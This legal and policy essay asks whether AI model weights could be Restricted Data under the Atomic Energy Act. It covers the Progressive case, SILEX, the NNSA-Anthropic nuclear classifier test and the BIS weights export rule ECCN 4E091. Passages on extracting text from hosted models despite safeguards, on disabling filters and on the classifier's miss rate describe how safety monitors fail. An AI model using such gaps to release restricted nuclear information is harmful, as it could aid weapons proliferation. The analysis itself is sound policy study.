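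In the mid-to-late 1960s the AEC asked four companies to stop their private research on enriching uranium with gas centrifuges. *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* records that they complied. But the companies had started out with AEC access permits, so their work was not independent of the government as a lone inventor's would be, which weakens the episode as a precedent for the born-secret rule.

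The case of KMS Fusion, a private company that worked on laser fusion in the early 1970s, is closer to a true test, but the evidence is thinner. Bryan Siebert, a former head of the Energy Department's classification office, told FAS that he recalled officials treating some of the company's technology as classified. *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* briefly mentions a dispute in those years over Restricted Data that an unnamed fusion company had generated, which fits his recollection.

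The best-documented case is SILEX, a process for enriching uranium with lasers. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2001), the Australian company Silex Systems had been developing the process since 1992, and the American company USEC bought rights to it in 1996. On 26 June 2001, the Department of Energy announced that the Energy Secretary had classified "certain elements" of the process as privately generated Restricted Data.

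*DOE Classifies Privately Held Info* (2001), published in the FAS newsletter Secrecy News, called this the first such use of the Act in over twenty years. An official told the newsletter that the process had been "non-adversarial" and that the owners would not contest the decision. FAS later described SILEX as the only case of its kind. It corrected this after Andrew Weston-Dawkes, who directed the classification office, recalled at least one other case, also involving laser separation. He added that the department had a long history of approaching private researchers about work that might need review.

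John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, is more famous than any of these companies. In 1976 he used public information to design an atomic bomb on paper, hoping to show that plutonium needed better protection. Zhang and Henderson write that the government classified his work and made it illegal to distribute under the Act. Neither *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* nor the officials FAS quoted mention Phillips among their examples, so his case is weaker evidence than SILEX, for which there is a signed public notice.

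None of these people or companies is known to have challenged the Act in court. Their cases show that firms often cooperate, especially when they may want government licences or customers later, but they don't show what happens when someone refuses.

### United States v. The Progressive

In 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It", an article by the freelance writer Howard Morland. Morland had worked out how a hydrogen bomb operates from public material and interviews with scientists and Energy Department employees. He and the magazine's editor, Erwin Knoll, argued that nuclear secrecy did little to protect the country and kept citizens out of decisions that belonged to them.

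The government went to court to stop the article. On 9 March federal judge Robert Warren issued a temporary order against publication, followed by a preliminary injunction on 26 March. The article was 3,350 words long, according to Time's *A judge uses "prior restraint"*.

The magazine's lawyers argued that everything in the article was already public, that other nations had the information or could get it, that the United States was not at war, and that the feared harm was guesswork. The government replied that the article contained a core of information that nobody had published before. It also argued more broadly that, even if every ingredient was public, the danger lay in presenting certain concepts together for the first time. On this view, information from public sources could become restricted when "drawn together, synthesized and collated" into something that threatened immediate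 and irreparable harm.

Experts disagreed about how much of the manuscript was new. In affidavits filed in *The United States vs. The Progressive*, one expert described it as more comprehensive and accurate than anything in the public literature, while another found nothing in it beyond what follows from well-known physical principles. Bethe, whose own article the AEC had cut in 1950, gave evidence for the government that sizeable parts of Morland's text should be Restricted Data.

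Warren (1979), in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, sided with the government on the facts. He found that the article contained concepts vital to the bomb's operation that he could not find in public sources. He also gave weight to Morland's skill in picking out the relevant facts and guessing correctly. As an example of such skill, he mentioned the physicist G. I. Taylor, who calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine.

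Warren thought the article might help a medium-sized nation get a hydrogen bomb sooner, when only five countries had one. He did not think it would let anyone build one in a basement, since that takes a large industry and many scientists.

On free speech, Warren began from the heavy presumption against any prior restraint. The Supreme Court had allowed a narrow exception in *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), giving the example of a newspaper that reveals troop movements in wartime. Warren held that technical information about the hydrogen bomb was comparable, because a nuclear war could begin without warning.

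Warren then distinguished the case from the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. He said that the history described events at least three years old, and that the government had shown little danger beyond embarrassment. The government had also lacked a specific statute in that case, whereas the Atomic Energy Act prohibited the disclosure in this one. Warren held that the Act was neither too vague nor too broad as applied to the article, and that "communicates" includes printing in a magazine.

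The judge seems to have decided by comparing the consequences of each possible mistake. Wrongly stopping the article would damage press freedom, but a later court or Congress could put that right, whereas wrongly allowing it "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". He added that the public could debate nuclear policy without the technical details.

The comparison is persuasive only if publication makes the catastrophe appreciably more likely, but Warren said just that the article "could possibly" speed up another country's programme. Without a minimum probability, the same reasoning would support an injunction against almost anything that might contribute to a large enough disaster.

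Warren seemed uneasy, and before ruling he offered the parties a panel of five mediators, as FAS had suggested. *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb* (1979) reported that the editors would not compromise on what they saw as a non-negotiable right.

The injunction lasted about six months. In June Warren heard arguments behind closed doors on a motion to lift it, but it stayed in place while the magazine appealed. In September a newspaper in Madison printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer from California, that contained much the same information. The government dropped the case because an injunction could no longer keep the information secret. According to *H-Bomb Scientists Suspected of Leaks*, its lawyers still asked the court to protect the secret filings, some of which they considered more sensitive than Morland's article. The U.S. Court of Appeals for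 the Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) records that the appeal was dismissed on 1 October because the dispute had become moot, meaning that the judges had nothing left to decide. The magazine published the article that November, according to Parker (2009) in *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*.

### What the case left open

Parker thinks that Warren's opinion still offers a precedent for later judges. It shows that a court may use the Act's injunction power against a publisher who never held a clearance. But it is a preliminary ruling by one trial judge and does not bind other courts. Warren had to find only that the government was likely to win. No appeals court decided whether he was right, and he ruled before courts had considered whether computer code counts as speech.

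The government's argument that a combination of purely public facts can be Restricted Data also remains unsettled. Warren did not have to decide this, because he found concepts in the article that were not public. His remarks on Morland's skill suggest that he would have accepted the argument.

Warren's treatment of the publisher's state of mind is just as uncertain a guide. Zhang and Henderson observe that once he had found the information dangerous, he largely assumed that the magazine had reason to believe it would cause injury. If other judges did the same, the mental element of the crime that carries up to ten years in prison would offer publishers little protection. A jury in a criminal trial might well want separate proof that the publisher had reason to believe the information would cause injury.

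The case also did not test the born-secret rule in its purest form, where a private person creates the secret first. FAS points out that Morland was describing a weapon the government had already invented and classified. The developers of SILEX did create a secret privately, but nobody has litigated a secret of that kind.

Secrecy News could name only one other law under which the government claims national security control over private information, the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. Under that act, officials review patent applications, and the patent office issues a secrecy order if a defence agency believes that publishing one would harm national security. The order lasts for up to a year unless officials renew it, and the inventor can claim compensation. The inventor therefore learns of the restriction when the order arrives, whereas under the Atomic Energy Act a person can hold Restricted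 Data before anyone has realised what it is.

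## Could a model's weights be Restricted Data?

A company could hold model weights for months before anyone realised they might be Restricted Data. The Atomic Energy Act's definition fits fairly well for Model A, which a weapons laboratory fine-tuned on secret documents. It fits much less well for Model B, which a company trained only on public text, and whether Model B's weights are Restricted Data may depend on a decision that no official is known to have made.

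### Information and the files that hold it

Weights are numbers, but that alone does not make them "data" under the Energy Department's rules implementing the Act, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018). The rules define information as facts, data or knowledge, "as opposed to the medium in which it is contained". They call the medium matter, which includes electronic files, and matter is classified if it "contains or reveals" classified information.

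Under these definitions a weights file is "matter", so an official only needs to decide whether someone could get a restricted fact out of it, not whether billions of numbers "concern" a bomb. "Contains" fits a passage the model has memorised. "Reveals" is broader and could cover a fact the model works out when a user asks.

"Reveals" must have some limit, though. A skilled person with a physics library and a computer could derive a good deal, yet nobody classifies the library. Model B falls somewhere between a library and a finished report, since it does part of the reasoning but may need a user who knows what to ask and can spot its mistakes. The most important question for Model B may be how much work a reader must do before a file no longer "reveals" a fact, and the rules don't specify this.

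A model's skill at physics would not be enough to make its weights Restricted Data. Officials presume that mathematics, physics, chemistry and engineering are unclassified, along with general descriptions of how factories produce nuclear material, but that detailed designs of nuclear explosives are classified. Before classifying anything new, they must also find that its release could reasonably be expected to cause undue risk. They consider how widely known it is, whether it would help another country or terrorists, and what the public would gain from its release. If they have significant doubt, they cannot classify it. A detailed and accurate design from Model B might meet this test, but an answer that repeated a standard textbook would not.

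The case for treating Model A's weights as Restricted Data is easier to make because the facts in its training documents are already restricted. Anyone holding matter that might contain Restricted Data must protect it at the highest classification level its contents might have until a trained reviewer has examined it. Model A's weights would therefore be secret in practice from the first training step on secret documents, before the laboratory had established what they retain and even if a later review found no Restricted Data in them.

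### When the secrecy would begin

A model that repeats a fact from a weapons report creates no new secret, but if it infers something new about weapon design, the rules presume the new fact is Restricted Data until the Department of Energy's Director of the Office of Classification decides.

It is much less clear when secrecy would begin for Model B. Zhang and Henderson suggest that open weights could be secret from the moment training encodes the information in them. But training changes the weights in very many small steps, and the developer can't tell which step made a restricted answer possible. Dating the secrecy from the model's first dangerous answer would be easier to apply, but it would have the odd result that the file became restricted without any change to the numbers in it.

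A third possible date is the day the Energy Secretary or Deputy Secretary signs a written decision under the rule on privately generated information. This date is the fairest to a company, which would at least learn that it held a secret, but it comes too late if the company has already published the weights.

That protection exists only in the regulations, not in the Act. The Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) sets the nuclear classification rules to expire in July 2031 unless the Secretary extends them. If they lapsed, the born-secret definition would remain in force without the signature requirement.

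### Publishing weights and answering questions

The Act punishes people for communicating Restricted Data, and Judge Warren held in the *Progressive* case that printing an article in a magazine counts. Posting weights for anyone to download looks similar, if the file reveals restricted facts. A hosted model is a harder case because, although the company's server sends the answer to a user, nobody at the company chose or read the words.

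Most of the difficulty lies in what the developer knew. A private company commits the lesser communication crime only if it has reason to believe that someone will use the data to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage. Zhang and Henderson think prosecutors might find evidence of this in the companies' own warnings. They quote Anthropic's October 2024 statement that frontier models were "substantially closer" to posing real risks in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They argue that a court could follow Warren in assuming the required state of mind, especially for a company that had predicted the danger.

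This argument stretches the statute. A general warning about a class of models does not show that a company had reason to believe a particular answer or file would be used to cause harm. Accepting the argument would also reward developers for not testing their models, because those that tested and published the results would be easier to convict. The argument is stronger against a developer that published the weights after its testers had found restricted answers. Such a developer would know that foreign governments could download the file.

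The government may have options besides prosecution. Zhang and Henderson write that the Energy Secretary or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could subpoena a developer to evaluate a suspected model's outputs, and the Attorney General could seek an injunction before a release.

### Whether a filter can change a file's status

Zhang and Henderson think that open weights may be born secret, while a filtered hosted model may be secret only in its outputs. This is because a host can screen every answer, but filtering is extremely difficult once people run the weights on their own machines.

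The problem with this reading is that it makes a file's legal status depend on something outside the file. Suppose identical copies of Model B run on two servers, and only one server has a filter. Only the unfiltered copy would be Restricted Data. An engineer who switched off the filter during testing would make the filtered copy Restricted Data too, and a thief who copied it might do the same. Nothing in the Act's definition makes status depend on safeguards like this, and a weapons report locked in a safe is still Restricted Data.

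It is also unclear how good the filter would have to be. Researchers have extracted most of a novel from some hosted models despite their safeguards, and Zhang and Henderson call safeguards added after training "fairly porous". They suggest the Act might already prevent the release of certain capable models.

A filter bears more naturally on whether Restricted Data is communicated. On this reading, weights that reveal Restricted Data are restricted wherever they are, but a host that blocks the dangerous answers does not communicate the data to its users. The definition stays unchanged and most customers can keep using the model, but the company's engineers and cloud provider would be holding restricted matter without clearances. Zhang and Henderson's version avoids this problem, which is a good reason for Congress or the department to adopt it as a new rule, but a weaker reason to think it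 is already the law.

They also suggest that only the weights "attributable to the nuclear information" might be secret. The rules let people who classify documents mark parts of them separately, but they are written for parts that someone can reasonably separate, such as paragraphs and sentences. A weight usually contributes to many different answers, and no accepted method divides a file into nuclear and non-nuclear weights. If one secret fact were somewhere in 70 billion weights, an official would probably have to restrict the whole file.

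Model A might be an exception if the laboratory kept its changes in a separate adapter file. The rules encourage authors to put restricted material in a classified addendum so that the rest can circulate, and an adapter could serve the same purpose, leaving the base model public. Merging the adapter into the base would lose this advantage and still not hide the changes, because anyone with both versions could subtract one from the other to recover them.

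Declassifying Model A would be harder than declassifying a report. Restricted Data is never declassified automatically after a set number of years, and department officials must review anything intended for public release. They can black out the restricted paragraphs of a report and release the rest, but before releasing a merged model they would have to be confident that further training had removed every restricted fact, or wait until all the facts the model might reveal had been declassified.

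### Secret combinations of public facts

Under the rules, unclassified facts can become restricted when combined in two ways. An association is two or more facts that together form a classified statement. A compilation is a large number of often similar pieces of information whose selection, arrangement or completeness adds enough value to justify classification.

Model B's dangerous answer would be an association if it combined a few public facts in a revealing way. Its weights look more like a compilation, but not a very good example of one, because the developer collected a broad sample of the web and did not select or arrange it to explain nuclear weapons. A model trained on a carefully chosen library of weapons-related physics would be much closer to what the rule describes, even if every paper in the library were public.

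Under the rules, an official "may" classify the result in both cases, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the information was secret from birth. An official trained as a classifier can classify a compilation only if a classification guide covers the topic; otherwise the Director decides. Classifying private information also requires the Secretary's written decision, so under the regulations alone Model B's weights would stay unrestricted until a senior official acted. The statute itself might restrict them sooner, under an argument about combined public facts that the government made in the *Progressive* case and Warren left undecided.

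A compilation classified by an official is never marked in portions, because no single part of it is secret. Applying this rule to weights would restrict the entire file rather than parts of it.

Neither rule addresses the case where a user asks Model B twenty questions, receives twenty unclassified answers and combines them in a notebook to form a restricted statement. Because the statement would exist only in the notebook, it would be hard to say that the company had communicated it or that the weights revealed it. Yet the user might never have worked it out without the model.

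### Models the government trains and installs

Most secrecy decisions inside the government are derivative, meaning that a trained human classifier looks up the subject in a guide or carries over the markings from a source document. The rules define a source document as one whose classified information is incorporated, paraphrased, restated or "generated in new form" in new matter. Training a model comes close to generating information in new form, so a classifier at a weapons laboratory could reasonably give Model A the same markings as its training documents.

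ECS's *Securing Sensitive AI*, a contractor's marketing page, states flatly that models trained on sensitive data inherit its classification. This is sensible advice, but the regulations do not mention trained models. A person classifying the weights without an applicable guide must refer the matter upwards. The Director then has 30 days to decide whether existing guidance covers the information and, if it does not, 90 days from receiving the matter to report a decision. Until then, the laboratory must protect the weights at least as Secret Restricted Data.

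No public guidance from the Department of Energy appears to explain how to classify trained weights. Its policy *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sets out principles for adopting and using the technology. Its *DOE AI Compliance Plan* (2025) describes checks against unintended disclosure when the department releases data, and a role for its lawyers in advising on some training data. The department limits access to its classification guides even when they are unclassified, so officials may well have more detailed instructions that outsiders can't see.

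In March 2026, the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) sent all agencies a notice on AI and classified information. It forbids staff to enter classified information into AI systems connected to the internet or to other unaccredited environments. It also distinguishes systems that learn from what users enter from those that stay fixed after deployment, which is the right distinction for addressing the risk of secrets ending up in weights. But it does not specify how to classify weights if that happens. The notice is based on the executive orders for ordinary classified and controlled information and does not list the Atomic Energy Act among its authorities.

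Intelligence agencies have faced a similar question about privacy. Feldman (2026) writes in *The Collection Fallacy* that, without guidance, an agency that acquired a commercial model could arguably be deemed to have "collected" the personal data used to train it. Rules on keeping and deleting those data would then apply to the model's weights, even though data are hard to delete from them.

Even a correctly marked Model A would be awkward to use, because one set of weights may contain material that not every user is entitled to see. Aalok Mehta, who formerly led AI policy at Google and OpenAI, raised this problem about the Pentagon's plan to train models on military secrets. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* explains that Mehta was less worried about a public leak than about a leak between departments whose staff have different clearances. If those secrets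 included Restricted Data, the Energy Department's rules would apply at the Pentagon too, because the department's authority over such data covers the whole government. Those rules also require a review of output from a classified computer system unless someone has already reviewed it or marked it as a working paper, so a model that drafts hundreds of pages a day could create a lot of work for reviewers.

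A commercial model that only answers questions is a simpler case, because answering them doesn't change its weights. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) installed OpenAI's o3 on Venado after moving the machine to a classified network. Staff conversations with o3 may contain Restricted Data and need protection, but the question about Model A's weights would apply to o3's only if the laboratory later trained o3 on those conversations.

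The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, could produce many models in between. The White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* calls for an integrated platform that uses federal scientific datasets to train models and build AI agents. According to Morrison Foerster's *Executive Order Establishes “Genesis Mission” to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*, the platform will combine federal, proprietary and open datasets with synthetic data from the Energy Department's computers, and must meet security requirements, including classification.

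Those requirements bring in the existing rules, which don't mention weights. Each dataset might be unclassified, but a model trained on all of them could still raise the question of whether the compilation is classified. Anyone at the department who wanted to publish such a model would first need a classification review if the model potentially contained Restricted Data. To do that review properly, the department would have to test the model with questions as well as check the list of datasets.

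### Testing for answers a company may not hold

A private developer that wants to know whether Model B can reveal nuclear secrets has no staff with security clearances to judge the model's answers, and the government cannot simply send the company the correct answers.

Anthropic began working on this in April 2024 with NNSA, the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons. NNSA staff spent a year questioning Claude, Anthropic's model, in a secure environment to see what it would reveal. They then listed signs that a conversation might be about developing weapons rather than about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. They wrote the list at a classification level that let them share it with Anthropic.

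Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations into categories. To test it without showing the government users' conversations, the company generated artificial prompts based on examples from NNSA. NNSA checked whether the classifier's scores matched the intended labels, and Anthropic made changes and repeated the process. The staff who built the classifier did not need to learn any restricted facts, because it flags suspicious conversations instead of comparing Claude's answers with those facts.

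In the published test, the classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the weapons prompts and raised no false alarms, and 96.2 per cent of its labels were correct. These figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the prompts were harmful. If h is the harmful share, then 1 − 0.052h = 0.962, which gives h ≈ 0.73. FedScoop reported that the test used more than 300 prompts, so only about 80 would have been harmless.

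The classifier raised no false alarms on eighty harmless prompts, which is encouraging, but at the 95 per cent confidence level its true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 4 per cent. Dangerous conversations also make up a much smaller share of real traffic than they did of the test. If one nuclear conversation in a thousand were harmful and the classifier wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the others, it would flag about ten innocent conversations for every harmful one.

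Anthropic found false alarms when it ran the classifier on some of Claude's traffic. When nuclear weapons in the Middle East were in the news, the classifier flagged conversations that were only about current events. A second system, which summarises groups of flagged conversations, identified these as harmless. The classifier also flagged test prompts from Anthropic staff who didn't know it was running, but the company gave no detection rate for real use.

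The arrangement shows that the government can help a company without declassifying anything, but it does not settle whether the weights could be Restricted Data. A classifier that flags a suspicious conversation does not determine whether Claude's reply would have contained Restricted Data. It is the kind of filter Zhang and Henderson have in mind, but it missed about one in twenty weapons prompts in testing and at first covered only part of the traffic. It also would not help with an open-weight model.

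Anthropic offered to share its approach with other leading developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Zhang and Henderson worry about companies outside that group. They argue that informal conversations with officials may work for a handful of large laboratories but that smaller developers need a clear process, and they want the government to publish thresholds at which a model raises a question of nuclear secrecy. They also want evaluators to examine open models that might contain nuclear information, and AI systems that could reconstruct it by doing research with other tools.

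In 2026 the federal government set up a classified review of frontier models' cybersecurity skills. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) says the review reportedly excludes open models. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank, has pointed out a separate loophole for models that a company has trained but not disclosed. A nuclear review with the same gaps would miss open weights, which nobody can recall, and any undisclosed model that a company's staff were already using.

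### Proposals for a new born-secret law

Some writers want to go further and make AI research itself secret. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, use the Atomic Energy Act as their main precedent. Under their proposal, developers would need government approval before releasing a model, as drug companies do before selling a drug, and researchers could not publish sensitive findings until the government declassified them. Secrecy would therefore apply mainly to the methods for building powerful models, while a licence would govern the weights.

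Mark and Scher think no agency can treat model weights as Restricted Data under present law. Courts now expect clear authority from Congress before an agency decides a question of great economic and political importance, and the Atomic Energy Act covers only nuclear subjects. Mark and Scher also expect a secrecy scheme for research to face a serious free-speech challenge as a prior restraint.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that Scher co-wrote, also cites the born-secret doctrine as a precedent. Its Article VIII would restrict research on more capable AI and more efficient AI chips, and set up a Research Controls division to sort restricted work into controlled and prohibited. The drafters acknowledge that private creation of Restricted Data raises an unresolved constitutional question. They take this as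 a reason to have a body that can make everyday decisions about where the boundary lies. Researchers could then consult that body, an option that people working alone on nuclear ideas have often lacked.

In late 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen said in a podcast interview that Biden administration officials had talked about classifying the mathematics behind AI, as the government had once classified areas of physics. This is one participant's recollection of private meetings, so it is weak evidence of an actual plan. His comparison with physics is also too broad under current law, because the department's rules presume theoretical and experimental physics to be unclassified and mainly restrict information specific to weapons, nuclear materials and military reactors.

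Zhang and Henderson are more doubtful about secrecy than their reading of the Act might suggest. They write that if ordinary people can use AI to reconstruct nuclear secrets, perhaps governments should concentrate on "downstream interventions" instead of restricting information. For nuclear weapons, that would presumably include guarding plutonium and enriched uranium.

### How far the nuclear comparison holds

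Nuclear experience supports keeping bomb designs out of published weights much better than it supports keeping powerful AI itself secret. Someone who gets a weapon design from Model B still needs fissile material and an industry to work it, so secrecy is only one of several obstacles. But a thief who steals the weights of a powerful general model needs only enough computers to run it.

Mark and Scher concede much of this. They cite the small number of nuclear states and the absence of widely publicised reports of nuclear-armed groups as possible signs that secrecy has worked, though they allow that its effect may have been indirect. They also note that nuclear engineering needs materials the public cannot easily obtain, which may not be true of AI. If nuclear secrecy was effective mainly because these materials were scarce, a secrecy law for AI would have to succeed without that scarcity.

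The number of people to watch is closer to that in the nuclear case. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers matter to frontier AI. Training a leading model also takes vast numbers of chips, which are hard to hide. But private companies build the leading models today, whereas the government ran nearly all nuclear work in 1946. An American secrecy law also would not bind those companies' competitors in China.

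Research needs far less equipment than a full training run. Scher cites an estimate that developers produced about half of the new methods used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two large language models, with less computing power than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. Some ideas can be shown to work only at a larger scale, where researchers are easier to detect. But the human researchers who now make monitoring feasible will matter less as AI systems take over more of the research, and those systems will be easy to copy.

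AI methods also change faster than bomb designs. The Energy Department reviews its nuclear classification guides at least once every five years, which is tolerable because a working bomb design remains useful to a new nuclear state for decades. A guide to dangerous AI methods would be badly out of date after five years. Mark and Scher calculate that federal approval to collect standard information from ten or more companies can take up to 208 days, and they want Congress to exempt AI regulators from such procedures. An exemption would let officials restrict new methods sooner, but it would also remove the public comment period in which researchers could tell officials that a method was already widely known.

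## Putting weights on an export control list

Export control law can list weights by name, whereas the Atomic Energy Act can restrict them only because of the nuclear facts they reveal. An entry listing weights was on the export control list from January 2025 to November 2026, but it covered only very large models whose developers kept the weights private, and the government never enforced it. No entry lists weights now, so to control a model trained on sensitive science, officials would have to use older entries for biological, nuclear and military technology.

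### Item, destination, user and use

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, controls exports of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. Its rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it.

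The exporter first looks for the item on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). BIS gave model weights the number 4E091, in which the 4 stands for computers and the E for technology (a D would mean software). The entry also gives reasons for control, such as regional stability or anti-terrorism, and the exporter checks these against the destination country. If any of them applies there, the exporter must get a licence or qualify for an exception. BIS reviews some licence applications with a presumption of approval and others with a presumption of denial.

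Anything that falls under the regulations but isn't on the control list is called EAR99. Most commercial goods are EAR99, according to the University of Georgia's *Export Control*, and need a licence only if the destination is under embargo or the user or use is prohibited. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, notes that unlisted items can come under control because of their end use or end user. An American who knows that a customer will use an unlisted file to develop biological weapons needs a licence to send it.

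The regulations define "technology" as information necessary for the development, production, use, operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul or refurbishing of an item. It can take any form, including conversation, formulae, tables and electronic media. Many entries are narrower and cover only technology "required" for a listed item, meaning the part peculiarly responsible for its controlled performance or functions. The weights of a general-purpose model aren't obviously for making or using any listed item, so BIS had to write an entry for them.

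### What ECCN 4E091 covered

The export control entry for model weights appeared in the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS reasoned that a model's weights are much harder to reproduce than its architecture and code, and that a single theft could give a terrorist group permanent use of the model.

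ECCN 4E091 covered the weights of any unpublished model trained with 10^26 or more mathematical operations. BIS treated the number of operations as a reasonable proxy for performance, and said it would consider better measures if they appeared. Developers had to count the operations used in pre-training and any later training, but not those used in collecting data.

The entry shows how to count operations for a single layer that connects I inputs to O outputs and so has N = I × O weights. Passing one example forward takes one multiplication and one addition per weight, or 2N operations. Computing the corrections on the backward pass takes another 4N. Training therefore takes 6N operations per example, or 6ND for D examples. For a language model, D is the number of tokens.

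| Model | Weights (N) | Tokens (D) | Operations (6ND) | Share of threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented frontier model | 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | 120% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | 6.3% |
| Evo 2, largest version | 40 billion | 9.3 trillion | 2.2 × 10^24 | 2.2% |
| Invented protein model | 3 billion | 1 trillion | 1.8 × 10^22 | 0.018% |

The formula overestimates the figure for models that use only some of their weights on each token, but even so, none of the smaller models comes close to the threshold. The protein model would need about 5.6 quadrillion tokens to reach it, roughly 600 times as much data as the DNA used to train Evo 2. A university training a model on its own laboratory measurements will never have that much data.

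BIS justified the rule partly by giving the example that a model trained on data about chemical compounds or biological sequences might help non-experts make weapons. But the threshold would have missed almost any specialised model of that kind.

BIS anticipated that a developer might avoid the count by using a large private model to write training text for a smaller one. If more than 10 per cent of the smaller model's training operations involved unpublished text from a single model, the developer had to add the operations used to generate that text. If the larger model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations used to train it. A smaller model distilled from a covered model could therefore need a licence even if its own training took few operations.

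Published weights were exempt, as they generally are under the EAR. So were models built on published weights, unless the extra training exceeded both 2.5 × 10^25 operations and 25 per cent of a benchmark amount of training. (BIS's explanation of the rule gives the first figure as 2 × 10^25, but the entry itself has 2.5.)

The entry also exempted an unpublished model if its developer had trained it with fewer operations than it would take to train a model as capable as the best published one. Every strong open-weight release, including foreign ones, would have widened this exemption. The Chinese model Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, while the entry was still in the regulations. Woodward and Rogoyski cite British and American tests in which K3 was worse at cyber-attacks than the leading closed models, though they think the gap is narrowing. If K3 did well enough on general benchmarks, its release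 could have freed some American companies' private weights from the licence requirement.

### Favoured countries and foreign-made weights

Exporters needed a licence for every destination, but a licence exception covered companies headquartered in the United States or 18 favoured places, including Britain, Japan, Germany, South Korea and Taiwan. These companies could also receive weights at their sites elsewhere, except in Macau or countries under a US arms embargo, such as China. BIS would presume that it should refuse a licence if the company was headquartered anywhere else.

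The exception for sites outside the favoured places came with security conditions. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text, includes requirements to keep weights on dedicated devices, vet staff and limit how fast data could leave through each interface. Any interface fast enough to extract the weights within six months had to be narrow and well defined. Foreign staff were mostly exempt if they were permanent employees of companies from favoured countries.

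The rule also brought weights produced abroad under the EAR if they met the threshold and the developer had trained them on advanced chips or servers that were themselves subject to the EAR. A French company that trained such a model in France would have needed American permission to send the weights to an Indian company, and would probably not have got it. Fine-tuning the model on other chips afterwards would not have changed this.

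These controls did not restrict customers who used a hosted model through an app or an API. BIS wanted to control where copies of the weights were stored, and it wanted the rest of the world to keep using American models.

### Twenty-two months without enforcement

The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but exporters did not have to comply until 15 May. Two days before that deadline, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to replace it.

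Many people took this as the end of the rule. The law firm Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* calls the rule rescinded in its headline, but its text describes an instruction not to enforce it. AGORA labelled the rule "defunct" before it was repealed. Legally, ECCN 4E091 stayed on the list for another 18 months.

| Date | What happened | Status of ECCN 4E091 |
|---|---|---|
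| 13 January 2025 | The rule took effect | In force, with compliance not yet due |
| 13 May 2025 | Commerce announced that it would not enforce the rule | In force but unenforced |
| 15 May 2025 | The compliance date passed | In force and due, but unenforced |
| 26 February 2026 | BIS sent a follow-up rule for White House review | Unchanged |
| 13 March 2026 | The White House budget office announced that BIS had withdrawn the follow-up rule | Unchanged |
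| 12 May 2026 | The Government Accountability Office ruled on the 2025 announcement | Unchanged |
| 19 November 2026 | A new BIS rule took effect | Removed |

BIS had planned to rescind parts of the Diffusion Rule and issue a more streamlined one, but it abandoned this follow-up rule, which attracted little attention. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026) reported the rule's submission to the White House, and its *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reported the withdrawal.

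In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, whether the announcement was itself a rule. If it was, the Congressional Review Act would have required the agency to send it to Congress before it took effect, giving Congress a chance to reject it. In its account of the request, the law firm Pillsbury noted that companies had to make their own risk-based decisions about compliance in the meantime.

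Commerce argued that it had only started a process and told the public how it would use its discretion. GAO disagreed in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). It concluded that Commerce should have sent the announcement to Congress because it applied to everyone the Diffusion Rule covered, had future effect and in practice suspended their obligations. GAO treated the planned repeal separately, as a step that was not yet final. It also noted Commerce's statement that the Diffusion Rule remained in the Code of Federal Regulations.

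The decision did not lead anyone to start enforcing the rule. When the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models a month later, it sent a letter to the company instead of using the existing entry on the control list.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which confirmed that nobody had ever enforced it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists ECCN 4E091 among the parts that BIS removed. An American company that sent covered weights to an Indian firm without a licence in August 2025 broke a rule that was legally in force, even if it was safe from prosecution, but would break no rule about weights by doing the same in December 2026.

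BIS still controls the computing power used for training. The November rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips if the exporter knows that a data centre will use them to provide large amounts of computing to companies based in China or other embargoed countries. American rules may therefore stop a Chinese company from renting the chips to train a model, but no entry on the control list stops an American developer from sending that company a trained model. Restrictions on particular users and uses could still prevent the transfer.

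### The entries closest to scientific data

Counting operations is convenient because developers plan the total before training starts, and checking it requires no secret knowledge. But the count does not depend on subject matter, so a model trained to translate novels could exceed 10^26 operations while one trained on data about dangerous pathogens stays far below that. List entries based on subject matter can cover the pathogen model, but officials then have to work out what its weights contain.

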